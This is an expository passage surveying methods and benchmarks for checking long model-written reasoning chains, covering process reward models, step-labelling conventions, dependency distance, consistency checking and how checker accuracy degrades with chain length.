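A finished proof should contain only claims that its writer still accepts, but the working that a model writes before its answer may also contain abandoned claims, because the model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The checker therefore has to track whether a later step withdraws a claim, as well as where the claim was made. A retraction ends the scope of a claim much as the end of a case does, but the only sign of it may be the word "wait".

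Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three process reward models on solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and others after correcting a mistake. MathShepherd-PRM-7B judged 79% of the error-free solutions correct but only 27% of the self-correcting ones. The figures were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 98% and 88% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Part of the drop depends on how a correct solution is defined. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as wrong if any step is wrong, so by their standard a checker should reject every self-correcting solution.

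Yang and colleagues label the steps after an error by two rules. Under "error propagation", a step is marked wrong if it builds on the error and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach. Under "error cessation", a step is marked correct if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach. A language model applies the rules and is given the reference answer. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of the labels from OpenAI's o1, 72.6% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% of those from GPT-4o. The team used 1.7 million labelled samples to train a process reward model with 7 billion parameters.

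One example is an 11-step solution that compares the average speeds of five runners. Step 5 divides 4 by 2.5 to find Briana's speed and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using this figure, and step 8 wrongly confirms it by dividing 2.5 by 4. Step 9 corrects the mistake and moves Briana up to second place, and steps 10 and 11 repeat the corrected result. The labels mark steps 5 to 8 as wrong and steps 9 to 11 as correct. Labels that stopped at the first error would have ended at step 5 and left out the correction.

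In the completing-the-square chain, these rules make steps 58 and 59 wrong and step 61 correct. Step 60 is less clear. It does not build on the error, so the paper's definition of the propagation rule does not cover it. But the labelling model is prompted to give 0 to any later step that neither corrects the error nor offers a new idea, whether or not the step builds on the error. A true remark that comes after a mistake could therefore count as wrong.

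On a test set drawn from 800 solutions, the new model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.828 for individual steps, compared with 0.768 for the best rival. These scores measure how well a model identifies correct steps, so the new model's recall of 0.806 is the share of correct steps it accepted, not the share of errors it caught. The comparison favours the new model because the test labels follow the same rules as its training labels.

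In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) shorten the chain before checking it. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the chain as a solution in clear steps, leaving out failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the chain itself overturned. A checker with 32 billion parameters then names the first wrong step in this summary and explains the error. The checker is prompted to judge a revised claim by its final version. If a solution tries several approaches, the checker should accept it as long as its final conclusions are correct and at least one approach is sound.

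To choose training examples, the team had the checker judge each solution several times. Four fifths of the solutions they sent to experts were those on which its verdicts varied most, and the rest were those on which it was consistent. Three experts reviewed each solution, ignoring flaws that two or three sentences could repair. The team kept a solution if all three found it correct, or if at least two placed an error within a two-step window. They allowed this window because some errors span several steps and do not belong to any one of them. This process produced more than 40,000 annotated solutions, including a test set of 2,202 called OPV-Bench. The window helps only when the marked steps are close together, so two experts who marked steps 31 and 58 would count as disagreeing.

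The final stage of training also rewards near misses. The checker receives −1 if it is wrong about whether the solution contains an error, and otherwise

R = λ^|ℓ̂ − ℓ*|

where ℓ̂ is the step it names, ℓ* is the step the experts marked, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, for example, naming a neighbouring step would earn 0.9, but naming step 31 instead of step 58 would earn only about 0.06.

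On OPV-Bench, without reference answers, Wu and colleagues report that their checker had an F1 score of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution contains an error, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. For naming the exact step, the scores were 74.7 and 67.3. Their checker had no such lead on ProcessBench. The best model at naming the exact step on that benchmark, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.3, but it scored 86.6 when an answer one step away also counted and 94.2 when it only had to detect an error. Much of its remaining disagreement with the experts was therefore about where the error was.

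This method depends on the quality of the summary. Models' own summaries left out too many intermediate steps, so the team had DeepSeek-V3 write new ones. They did use existing summaries to screen 674,000 solutions from a training set. Experts examined 50 of the solutions the checker flagged and found 44 of the flags justified. Two of the six unjustified flags came from gaps that the summary had introduced. A summary could also hide an error, and OPV-Bench would not reveal this, because its experts labelled the summaries. The benchmark also does not test long dependency distances, since the summaries average about seven steps.

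### Where the penalty falls in training

The choice of convention matters most when step labels, or the scores of a checker trained on them, are used as rewards for the model that writes the chains. In the completing-the-square chain, every convention correctly penalises step 58 and not step 31. In the harder logarithm example, a first-error label penalises the definition in step 3, and the model gets no signal that step 50 ignored it. If the labeller overlooks the misreading in step 3, step 50 is penalised instead, although its derivative, 1/x, is correct for the logarithm in the problem.

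If every step that rests on an error is marked wrong, early mistakes bring many more penalties than late ones. An error at step 5 of a 60-step chain can make 56 steps wrong, while an error at step 58 can affect at most three. This may be reasonable, since a bad definition spoils more of the argument, but many of the penalties then fall on valid inferences. Step 59 follows from step 58, and penalising it could discourage a sound pattern of reasoning. On the other hand, a model should go back and fix its mistakes, and the rules of Yang and colleagues favour this by penalising steps that carry on from an error and rewarding steps that correct it. A separate label for inherited errors would let a trainer penalise step 58 fully and step 59 less, or not at all.

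The way a checker combines its step scores has a similar effect. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with one step at 0.05 scores at most 0.05, even if the next step repairs the mistake. Yang and colleagues use only the last step's score, so a repaired mistake may not lower the solution's score.

It is not yet clear which convention produces the model that writes the best proofs. Lightman, Yang, Wu and their colleagues used their checkers to choose among solutions or possible next steps, not to train the model that wrote the solutions.

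### Whether the first error is enough

A checker has good reason to stop at the first error. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so labels on later steps cannot change the verdict. Wu and colleagues add that later steps are mathematically unsound, even when they are valid in isolation, because they build on faulty premises. If the writer fixes the first error and resubmits the proof, the next check can find the next error.

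Yang and colleagues tested whether labels after the first error are useful for training. They trained process reward models on the same solutions with and without these labels, and had each model choose among 64 solutions to every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model trained on the full labels chose correctly for 79.2% of the problems, and the model trained on labels only up to the first error did so for 78.0%. When the team added solutions to give the second model as many labels as the first, it also reached 79.2%, and it did slightly better than the first when choosing among 16 or 32 solutions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, another competition, the models differed by only one or two problems. Labels after the first error therefore seem to help about as much as the same number of labels on new solutions. They are useful when solutions are expensive to produce,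 but this test does not show that a checker learns anything different from them.

The result may not carry over to much longer chains, though. Solutions to MATH500 problems in this study averaged 13 steps. A fault that depends on a much earlier statement can occur only late in a chain, and a late step gets a label only if every step before it was correct. If each step had an independent 2% chance of introducing an error, about 32% of chains would have a label at step 58. With a 5% chance, about 5% would. First-error labels would therefore give a checker few such faults to train on. ProcessBench has a similar gap, since many of its errors are in the first few steps.

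Later labels can also change the verdict when a chain corrects itself. The chain may have already withdrawn its first error, while a later error still stands and undermines the conclusion. A label on the first error would then point to a claim that no longer matters. Wu and colleagues can rely on first-error labels because their summaries are meant to remove withdrawn claims before the check begins.

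## How much a checker has to carry from step to step

Some arguments give a checker much more to keep track of than others, and a graph shows the difference. The graph has one point for each step and an edge from each step to each of its premises, including those it uses without citing. In the completing-the-square chain, step 58 has edges to step 4 (p is odd), step 12 and step 31 (p = 2). Its dependency distance is 54, the length of its longest edge, which goes to step 4.

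### Checking through a window

Suppose a checker sees a step and only the w steps before it. It sees every premise only if the step's dependency distance is at most w or the chain restates the more distant premises within those w steps. With w = 30, a checker at step 58 would see "p = 2" and could reject the step. With w = 20, it would see only steps 38 to 57, where p = 2 may not appear, so step 58 would look routine.

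A restatement helps only if the checker can confirm it. If step 57 reads "recall that p = 2", a checker with a window of w = 20 steps cannot compare it with step 31. It could confirm a restatement at step 51, which is 20 steps after step 31, and would still have step 51 in view at step 58. A chain of n steps that relies on the same k statements throughout needs about kn/w repetitions in total. For 200 steps, five statements and a window of ten, that is about 100 repetitions, any of which could contain an error.

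*ContextPRM* (2025) describes a process reward model with w = 1, whose input for each step is the question, the previous step and the step itself. It is trained to recognise whether the move from one step to the next is coherent. The team also had GPT-4o-mini relabel 84,098 training chains, counting non-sequiturs and irrelevant turns as errors. The new labels marked an error in 25% of the chains previously labelled entirely correct, and moved the first error forward in 57% of the others.

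The test used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects, with 128 candidate solutions to each question. In nine subjects far from mathematics, such as law and history, weighting the candidates' votes by the new model's scores improved accuracy by 6.5% over a plain majority vote. Using scores from VersaPRM, an earlier model that reads all the preceding steps, improved it by 2.2%. In mathematics, the new model did 2.2% worse than VersaPRM.

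This is weak evidence about long dependences. When the team narrowed the window but kept the old labels, accuracy hardly changed. Either most errors in these chains can be detected from the step before, or the model with the wider window made little use of the extra steps. A checker with w = 1 cannot detect the fault in step 58 unless p = 2 appears in the question or step 57.

### The statements still needed

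A checker that reads a chain once, in order, and cannot look back has to store some of the statements it has read. After step i, it still needs those from steps 1 to i that a later step uses as a premise. The table lists these statements for the twelve-line proof in Suppes's style, based on the premises in each line's "Source" column. The last column counts every line that a later line would be allowed to use if the proof had Jaśkowski's boxes.

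| After line | Lines still needed | Number | Lines in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1, 2, 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 11 | 1, 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | none | 0 | 1 |

The checker never has to keep more than five statements in its notes, even though the last line depends on the first. Of the 15 edges in the graph, 13 span at most four lines. The other two run from lines 11 and 12 back to the assumptions they discharge, so a four-line window would be enough for every step except closing the two outer boxes.

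The count of five depends on hindsight, though. Someone who has just read line 4 cannot know that line 3 will not be used again. To be safe, they would have to keep every line that is still in force, which means eight lines after line 8. That number falls only when a box closes, so a reader who doesn't notice the end of a scope won't know that they can discard its lines.

Proof complexity, the study of how long and how large proofs have to be, has a related measure called space. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (Nordström, 2013) surveys it for resolution, a proof system whose main rule derives "B or C" from "B or x" and "C or not x". A resolution proof shows that a given set of such statements is contradictory. The proof can be pictured on a blackboard, where each step copies down a given statement, adds a consequence of what is already there, or erases something.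 The proof's space is the largest number of statements on the board at any time.

If a contradiction has a resolution proof of L lines, it also has one whose space is at most of order L/log L. For some contradictions, every resolution proof needs space of that order. Since L/log L grows almost as fast as L, some arguments need a large working state however the writer orders the steps. Space can be smaller than the count in the table, because the writer can erase a statement and derive it again later. But deriving it again adds steps, and the survey describes contradictions for which saving space makes the proof longer.

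### Why comparing pairs is not enough

A checker that keeps no notes and only compares steps two at a time will miss conflicts that do not appear in any pair. This is true even if it compares every pair, which a computer can manage, since a chain of 200 steps has 200 · 199/2 = 19,900 pairs. For example, the statements p, "if p then q" and "not q" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. The first two are both true when p and q are true, the first and third when p is true and q is false, and the second and third when p and q are both false. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an everyday example: a train arrives at 8 or at 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9.

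Comparing three or four steps at a time does not solve the problem either. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for every N of at least 3 there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims that are consistent in pairs but not together. Hotel rooms illustrate their construction, which is related to graph colouring. Suppose N guests have N − 1 rooms, and for each pair of guests there is a claim that the two have different rooms. The claims cannot all be true, because at least two guests must share. But removing any one claim allows its two guests to share a room, and the remaining claims can then all be true. With 20 guests there are 190 claims, and any 189 of them are consistent.

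Comparing pairs also produces false alarms. Song and colleagues point out that if one alleged contradiction is enough to reject a text, a longer text is more likely to be wrongly rejected. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per pair, comparing every pair among 200 consistent steps would produce about 20 alleged contradictions. Assumptions from different cases, such as "p is odd" and "p = 2", would produce more.

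He and colleagues also describe a set of claims whose consistency depends on every claim. The set can be pictured as a row of switches. Each claim states whether a switch is in the same position as the one before it or the opposite position, and the final claim states that the last switch matches the first. The claims are consistent exactly when the number of "opposite" claims is even, so reversing any one of them changes whether the set is consistent. Splitting the set in two and checking each half also fails, because each half is consistent on its own. But a reader who takes the claims in order has to remember only whether the current switch matches the first, so detecting a conflict that involves the whole text can require very little memory.

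A better way to search for conflicts is QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm that He and colleagues use. It splits an inconsistent set in two and, if neither half is inconsistent alone, searches each half together with statements from the other. With a perfect judge of consistency, it isolates a conflict of k statements among m using on the order of k log m questions. For three statements among 200, 3 · log₂ 200 is about 23. But the first questions concern large sets, so the judge must be able to recognise when many statements conflict as a group. Their judge is a language model, which they expect to become less reliable as more claims interact.

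### How small error rates add up

Even a checker that has all the premises makes mistakes, and it has more chances to make them in a long proof. Suppose it rejects 1% of correct steps, independently at each step. It accepts every step of a correct 200-step proof with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so it flags about 87% of such proofs. To flag only 5% of them, it would have to reject at most about one correct step in 3,900. GPT-5 rejected 5.6% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify. At that rate, a correct 50-step proof would have about a 6% chance of passing.

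False alarms can also make a checker miss a real error if it stops at its first flag. If the only error is at step 58, the checker reaches that step with probability 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.56. If it catches 80% of real errors, it flags the right step only 45% of the time. If it continues to the end of a 200-step chain instead, it flags about two correct steps on average.

These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent. If the mistakes cluster, for instance because the checker mishandles one kind of notation, they affect fewer proofs. An average false-alarm rate of 1% per step could mean flagging anything from 1% to 100% of correct proofs. Clustering also makes it less useful to check each flagged step again. Two independent checks would wrongly reject 0.01% of correct steps, and so about 2% of correct 200-step proofs, but the same checker may well repeat its mistake. Requiring two flags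 would also reduce the share of real errors caught, from 80% to 64% if the misses are independent.

Process reward models face a similar problem when a user combines their step scores into one score for a whole solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, analyse what happens when the scores are multiplied. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct, given that all the earlier steps are, and let û_t be the model's estimate. A solution of T steps is entirely correct with probability u₁ · u₂ · … · u_T. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the combined score is

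Δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T, where δ_t = log û_t − log u_t.

The analysis assumes that the random part of each δ_t has a variance of at least σ². It also assumes that errors at different steps do not cancel too much, so that their covariances, added over all pairs of steps, come to at least −γT. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. Therefore

E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2γ)T,

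and if σ² is greater than 2γ, the mean squared error grows at least in proportion to the length of the chain. For example, if the errors are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of Δ is 0.3 after 9 steps and 1 after 100. An error of 1 in the logarithm means that the combined score is wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

Lee and colleagues' bound for outcome reward models does not depend on T, but they assume from the start that the variance of such a model's error has a limit independent of T. Their proof does not rule out that a model might well make larger errors when scoring a 200-step solution than a ten-step one. The theorem for process reward models has gaps too. A trained classifier always gives the same solution the same score, so the randomness has to come from something else, such as differences between training runs. They also assume that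 if the final step is correct, the earlier steps are too, but 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

The experiments compared direct and generative versions of outcome and process reward models. In mathematics, the direct process reward model did better overall than the direct outcome reward model, as in earlier work. On MMLU-Pro, where a language model had supplied the step labels, the two were about equal. The generative outcome reward model did best there, and the generative process reward model did much worse.

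As solutions became longer, both process reward models lost accuracy relative to the outcome reward models. The team also compared each checker's improvement over a majority vote with solution length across subjects. The generative process reward model tended to improve less in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), while the correlations for the two outcome reward models were positive, at 0.32 and 0.40. The correlation for the direct process reward model was only −0.06, although the theorem also covers this model. That model used the lowest step score instead of the product, so the experiment does not test the theorem exactly. Using the lowest score does not remove the effect of length, because a single step score that is far too low can still give a good solution a low overall score.

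These results have other possible explanations besides accumulating errors. The team trained the generative models only on written checks that agreed with the labels, and a check by the process version had to agree at every step up to the first error. This filter removed many long solutions and left the process version with 94,156 training examples, compared with 171,780 for the outcome version. The process reward models also did particularly badly on solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, and on these solutions the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

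The outcome reward models performed significantly worse when the team replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. The models evidently use the intermediate steps rather than simply recognising right answers, which makes it more likely that length affects their errors.

### What a transformer can pass forward

A full-context check gives a model every premise, but the model may still be unable to use them together. Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and build an internal representation at each one. Each representation can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so the representations for step 12 are fixed before the model reaches step 58 and can't depend on what step 58 will need. The model can still fetch information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention.

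In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) propose that transformers can pass only a limited amount of information forward. Their mathematical model cuts the input at any point into an earlier and a later part. A solver who has the later part must solve the problem using a summary of the earlier part and *b* tokens from it, selected one at a time. The summary is at most *a* bits long and is written without seeing the later part. Computation is unlimited. A problem is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and hard if *a* or *b* has to grow with the input.

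Looking up a single item is easy in this sense, with a = 0 and b = 1, wherever the item is. Distance alone therefore does not make a task hard in the model, but having to combine pieces of information can. Given a list of numbers, it is easy to decide whether the last number and some earlier one add up to a multiple of m, because the last number determines what to look for. It is hard to decide whether the last number and two earlier ones do so, because neither of the two can be identified without the other. Similarly, a step checker can easily find a conflict between a step and one earlier statement, but a conflict that arises only from two earlier statements taken together is hard to find. Deciding whether a graph has a path from one point to another is also hard, and checking whether a conclusion follows through a chain of implications is a problem of this kind.

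The hardness proofs rely on counting. A summary that is *a* bits long has only 2^*a* possible values, so among more than 2^*a* different beginnings, at least two have the same summary. Schnabel and colleagues construct beginnings whose selected tokens also match, and an ending that makes the correct answers differ. The checker has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer to both and must be wrong on one.

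Schnabel and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini that answered without written reasoning. Most did well on the easy problems at all lengths, but none did better than guessing on the hard problems at length 200. With hotel reviews, models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. Allowing up to about 250 words of written reasoning helped a little. Two models that could reason at any length, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Schnabel and colleagues do not know what causes the limit. They also caution that a model may fail on a problem they classify as easy.

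Written reasoning helps because the model can store intermediate results in the text and read them again. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with enough written steps, a = 2 and b = 3 suffice for any problem a computer can decide, though the number of steps can be very large. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that for three of the hard problems, including paths in a graph, the amount of written reasoning has to grow at least in proportion to the input. GPT-5.2 used roughly proportional amounts, and models did substantially worse when the team restricted them to too little reasoning. Following a trail of references takes less work, since the work depends on the number of links and not on the length of the text.

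A process reward model that outputs a score directly can't write out any reasoning first. This may not matter much for step 58, where the model only has to look up "p = 2", provided it has learned that completing the square requires that lookup. It matters more when a step conflicts with several results from different parts of the chain. A generative process reward model can work through those results in writing before it scores the step. But if every step needed written reasoning in proportion to the text before it, the total amount of reasoning for a chain of n steps would grow with n².

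### Proofs that need only local checks

The theorem about written steps relies on keeping every dependence short. Schnabel and colleagues have the model simulate a Turing machine, a simplified computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The model writes out the whole tape and the machine's state after every move, so each new symbol depends on only a few earlier ones.

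Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin, working independently in the early 1970s, used such a record to show that local conditions can express any computation of this kind. When a machine checks a formal proof, we can write its tape after each move as one row of a table, with the state marked at the head's position. The head moves at most one cell at a time, so the content of a cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The table is correct if the first row contains the proof and every later cell agrees with the three above it. The proof is valid if the last row shows that the machine accepted it.

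Someone checking the table therefore never has to compare more than four cells at once. If step 58 uses an assumption from step 4, the assumption is on the tape, and each row repeats it until then. The working state is no smaller, but each row contains all of it, so the checker does not have to remember it.

This makes the text much longer. A machine that makes T moves can visit up to about T cells, so the table may have on the order of T² entries. A check that takes a million moves could need a table with 10¹² entries. The checker also has to examine the whole table, because one wrong cell may turn a rejection into an acceptance.

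The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows that a formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correctly rewritten proof. If the statement has no proof within the length allowed, the checker rejects any text with probability at least one half. Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance to less than one in a million.

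The rewriting spreads each mistake over the whole text. For example, one can treat 200 values as points on the graph of a polynomial of degree at most 199 and write down the polynomial's values at 20,000 points, modulo a prime slightly larger than 20,000. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 199 points, so changing one of the original 200 values changes at least 99% of the text. Further random tests check that the text is close to the values of some such polynomial and that the values obey the local rules of the table.

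A long dependency distance is thus partly due to how the argument is written, since the same argument could repeat "p = 2" next to every step that needs it. The extreme versions are too long and obscure for people to read, and the PCP check shows only that a proof probably exists, not which step of the original argument was wrong. Both methods also start from a formal proof, and to produce one from ordinary prose, someone first has to work out what each step depends on.

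## How model checkers fare as chains and contexts grow

Language models usually score worse at checking longer chains, even though looking up one earlier statement is equally easy at any distance in the mathematical model of Schnabel and colleagues. These results don't conflict, because long chains differ from short ones in more than the distance between a step and its premises, and most tests change several things at once.

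### Four quantities that grow together

A test can vary a step's dependency distance, the total length of the chain (the amount of text a checker has to read), and the position of the error. If the checker must locate the error, the test can also vary the number of steps it has to choose from.

The table is based on a sixty-step version of the completing-the-square chain, with twenty true but irrelevant remarks added, each counted as a step. The wrong step completes the square modulo 2.

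| Change to the chain | Total length | Dependency distance of the wrong step | Position of the wrong step | Steps to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 steps | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| Remarks added after step 60 | 80 steps | 54 | 58 | 80 |
| Remarks added before step 4 | 80 steps | 54 | 78 | 80 |
| Remarks added between steps 31 and 58 | 80 steps | 74 | 78 | 80 |
| Same steps in twice as many words | Twice the text | 54 | 58 | 60 |

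A fair test of dependency distance would compare the chain with the remarks before step 4 to the one with the remarks between steps 31 and 58. Both chains contain the same sentences and the same error at the same position, so only the distance differs.

Even if a checker's skill is constant, it is less likely to pick out the wrong step in a longer chain, because more correct steps could look suspicious by chance. Suppose a checker gives each step a suspicion score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for correct steps and 2 for the wrong step. The wrong step scores higher than any particular correct step 92% of the time, regardless of chain length. But it gets the highest score in only 67% of ten-step chains and 39% of sixty-step chains. Asking the checker to judge one chosen step avoids this effect.

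If the checker stops at its first flag, the error's position also matters, because a later error has more steps before it that the checker could wrongly flag. In chains from real use, harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so the errors in long chains may also be subtler.

### Puzzles with one to five deductions

An experiment in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of score matters. The team used ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, with statements such as "every impus is temperate". Each deduction, or "hop", takes more than one statement, so a five-hop solution can have up to 13 statements. They negated half of the statements in each correct solution and had four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) label every statement as true or false.

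The share of statements labelled correctly stayed nearly constant from one hop to five, whichever method the models used, but the share of solutions with every label right fell. A constant level of skill explains both results. A checker that is right about 95% of statements, independently of each other, gets every label right in 77% of five-statement solutions, 51% of 13-statement solutions and 5% of 60-statement solutions. At 65% per statement, the figure for 13 statements is below 1%, which is consistent with the simpler methods getting almost no five-hop solutions entirely right.

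The best method, called Veracity Search, looks for the list of labels v with the highest value of

R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z)

where x is the puzzle, z is the solution with its errors, y* is the correct final answer, and P is the probability the language model gives to the labels and the answer together. The search changes one label at a time. It always accepts a change that raises R and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it to escape from a list that only looks good compared with its neighbours. This method labelled more than 85% of statements correctly at every length, 20 to 25 points above the simpler methods.

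Veracity Search needs the correct final answer, which a checker often lacks. Its labels were therefore used to train two models that check a solution without the answer. The larger one was trained only on four-hop solutions but labelled about 96% of statements correctly in both three-hop and five-hop solutions.

A skill learned at one length thus carried over to another, but only over a narrow range. Solutions of 13 statements are too short to test steps that depend on much earlier statements, and in ordinary chains far fewer than half of the statements are wrong.

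### Records of agents using tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 records of agents at work, with 8,509 steps in total. Human experts labelled each step +1 if correct and useful, 0 if neutral or exploratory, and −1 if wrong or harmful. A step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The team then gave each record as a whole to 20 language models and asked them to label every step.

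Step accuracy is the share of a model's labels that match the experts'. First-error accuracy is the share of records in which a model places the first −1 correctly, or correctly finds none. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash Preview that reasons in writing before it answers, had a step accuracy of 81.6% and a first-error accuracy of 65.8%.

Depending on the model, step accuracy was 3.8 to 13.5 points lower and first-error accuracy was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower on the longest quarter of the records from each source. The leading models generally lost less accuracy than smaller open ones. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost a lot of accuracy when it answered directly but was fairly stable when it reasoned first. This agrees with the theoretical results on written reasoning, but the evidence comes from only one model.

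First-error accuracy falls further partly because it gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose the first mistake is at step 5 of a 20-step record and every later step depends on it. A model that places the mistake at step 7 mislabels only two steps, so its step accuracy is 90%, but its first-error accuracy is zero. Fan and colleagues' results show that first-error accuracy depends on record length, although they describe it as "not influenced by trajectory length". Their description is true in the sense that long and short records count equally in the average.

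The longest records may also contain more errors, since failed attempts were longer on average than successful ones in three of the four task sources. The two models whose mistakes the team analysed gave +1 too often, which doesn't hurt their accuracy on records without errors. For example, a model might correctly judge 90% of error-free records and find the first error in 45% of the others. If the share of flawed records rose from half to three quarters, its first-error accuracy would drop from 67.5% to about 56%, even though it checked each kind of record as well as before.

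The experts' labels are also uncertain. Two experts labelled every record and agreed on 89.1% of the steps before discussing the rest. If their disagreements were independent from step to step, they would have agreed on every step in only about 16% of 16-step records. Long records are therefore more likely to contain debatable labels, which would lower even a perfect checker's score.

If length were the main difficulty, the source with the longest records should be the hardest to check. For each source, the table gives the approximate average record length and how accurately four models find the first error after writing out their reasoning.

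| Source and type of task | Steps per record | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 4 | 70.4% | 69.2% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| GAIA: research on the web | 7 | 65.2% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 46.4% |
| BFCL: sequences of tool calls | 10 | 64.0% | 54.4% | 44.4% | 35.2% |
| τ²-Bench: customer service | 14 | 63.6% | 65.6% | 53.6% | 61.6% |

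All four models did best on the shortest records. But DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-30B-A3B did much better on τ²-Bench than on GAIA, even though τ²-Bench records are about twice as long. The type of task evidently matters at least as much as the number of steps.

τ²-Bench is also the source most relevant to distant dependences. First errors there tend to come late, often because the agent breaks a policy. The policies are in the instructions at the start of the record, so they work like a standing condition in a proof. The scores in the table suggest that some models can apply such a condition many steps later, but this is weak evidence. About half of the τ²-Bench records are successful attempts, and a model gets full credit for approving a record with no errors.

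Fan and colleagues also tested whether keeping track of earlier mistakes helps. For each task in a set of GAIA tasks, models chose the best of eight attempts, based partly on their own step labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 with written reasoning picked a successful attempt for 64.2% of the tasks when it had to carry a mistake forward to the steps that depended on it, and for 50.9% when it judged each step independently. Without written reasoning, it did slightly better judging steps independently (52.8% against 49.1%). Carrying mistakes forward may therefore help only a checker that can work out which steps they affect.

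The 20 models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the drops on long records may be smaller now.

### Long working by reasoning models

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, with the long chains of thought that reasoning models wrote to solve them. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. Single steps were often too small to be worth labelling, so GPT-4 grouped them into sections, each with its own subtask. A chain has 16 sections on average and at most 53. Human annotators marked the sections that contained errors.

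Critic models read all of the working and listed every section they classified as wrong. Process reward models scored each section in turn, and a section counted as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the dataset mean. The best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, had an average F1 score of 40.8, and the best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had 29.2.

The critics did markedly worse on reasoning of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on reasoning of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. The process reward models did about equally well at all lengths, though worse than the critics overall. He et al. attribute this stability to process reward models assessing the sections in turn instead of the whole text at once.

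There are other possible explanations. A checker with a low score has less room to fall. The two types of checker also decide differently how many sections to flag. With a fixed threshold, a process reward model will tend to flag more sections in longer working, but a critic that always lists two or three errors will miss more as the number of errors grows. The score expected from guessing also falls with length. If one section is wrong and a checker picks one at random, its expected F1 score is 20% with five sections and 5% with twenty.

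Another analysis measured how well a model narrows the search for errors. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored the sections of each solution, the lowest-scoring section was wrong 49% of the time. The five lowest-scoring sections covered 83% of the errors on average, counting at most five errors per solution. Five sections picked at random from 16 would cover about 31% of the errors if there were no more than five. Locating an error exactly is thus a much stricter test than finding its approximate location, as it was in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

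Most models were also best at recognising calculation errors and worst at strategy errors, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring 36% and 23% respectively. A wrong calculation can often be spotted from its own section, but recognising a poor strategy requires the problem and the rest of the working. This need for context could explain the gap, but people may also find it less clear what counts as a strategy error. If longer working contains more strategy errors, that alone could lower the models' scores.

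Token counts are a poor measure of how much a checker has to retain, because a section can add hundreds of tokens without adding anything that a later section depends on. Annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant, and about 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work did not lead to the right answer.

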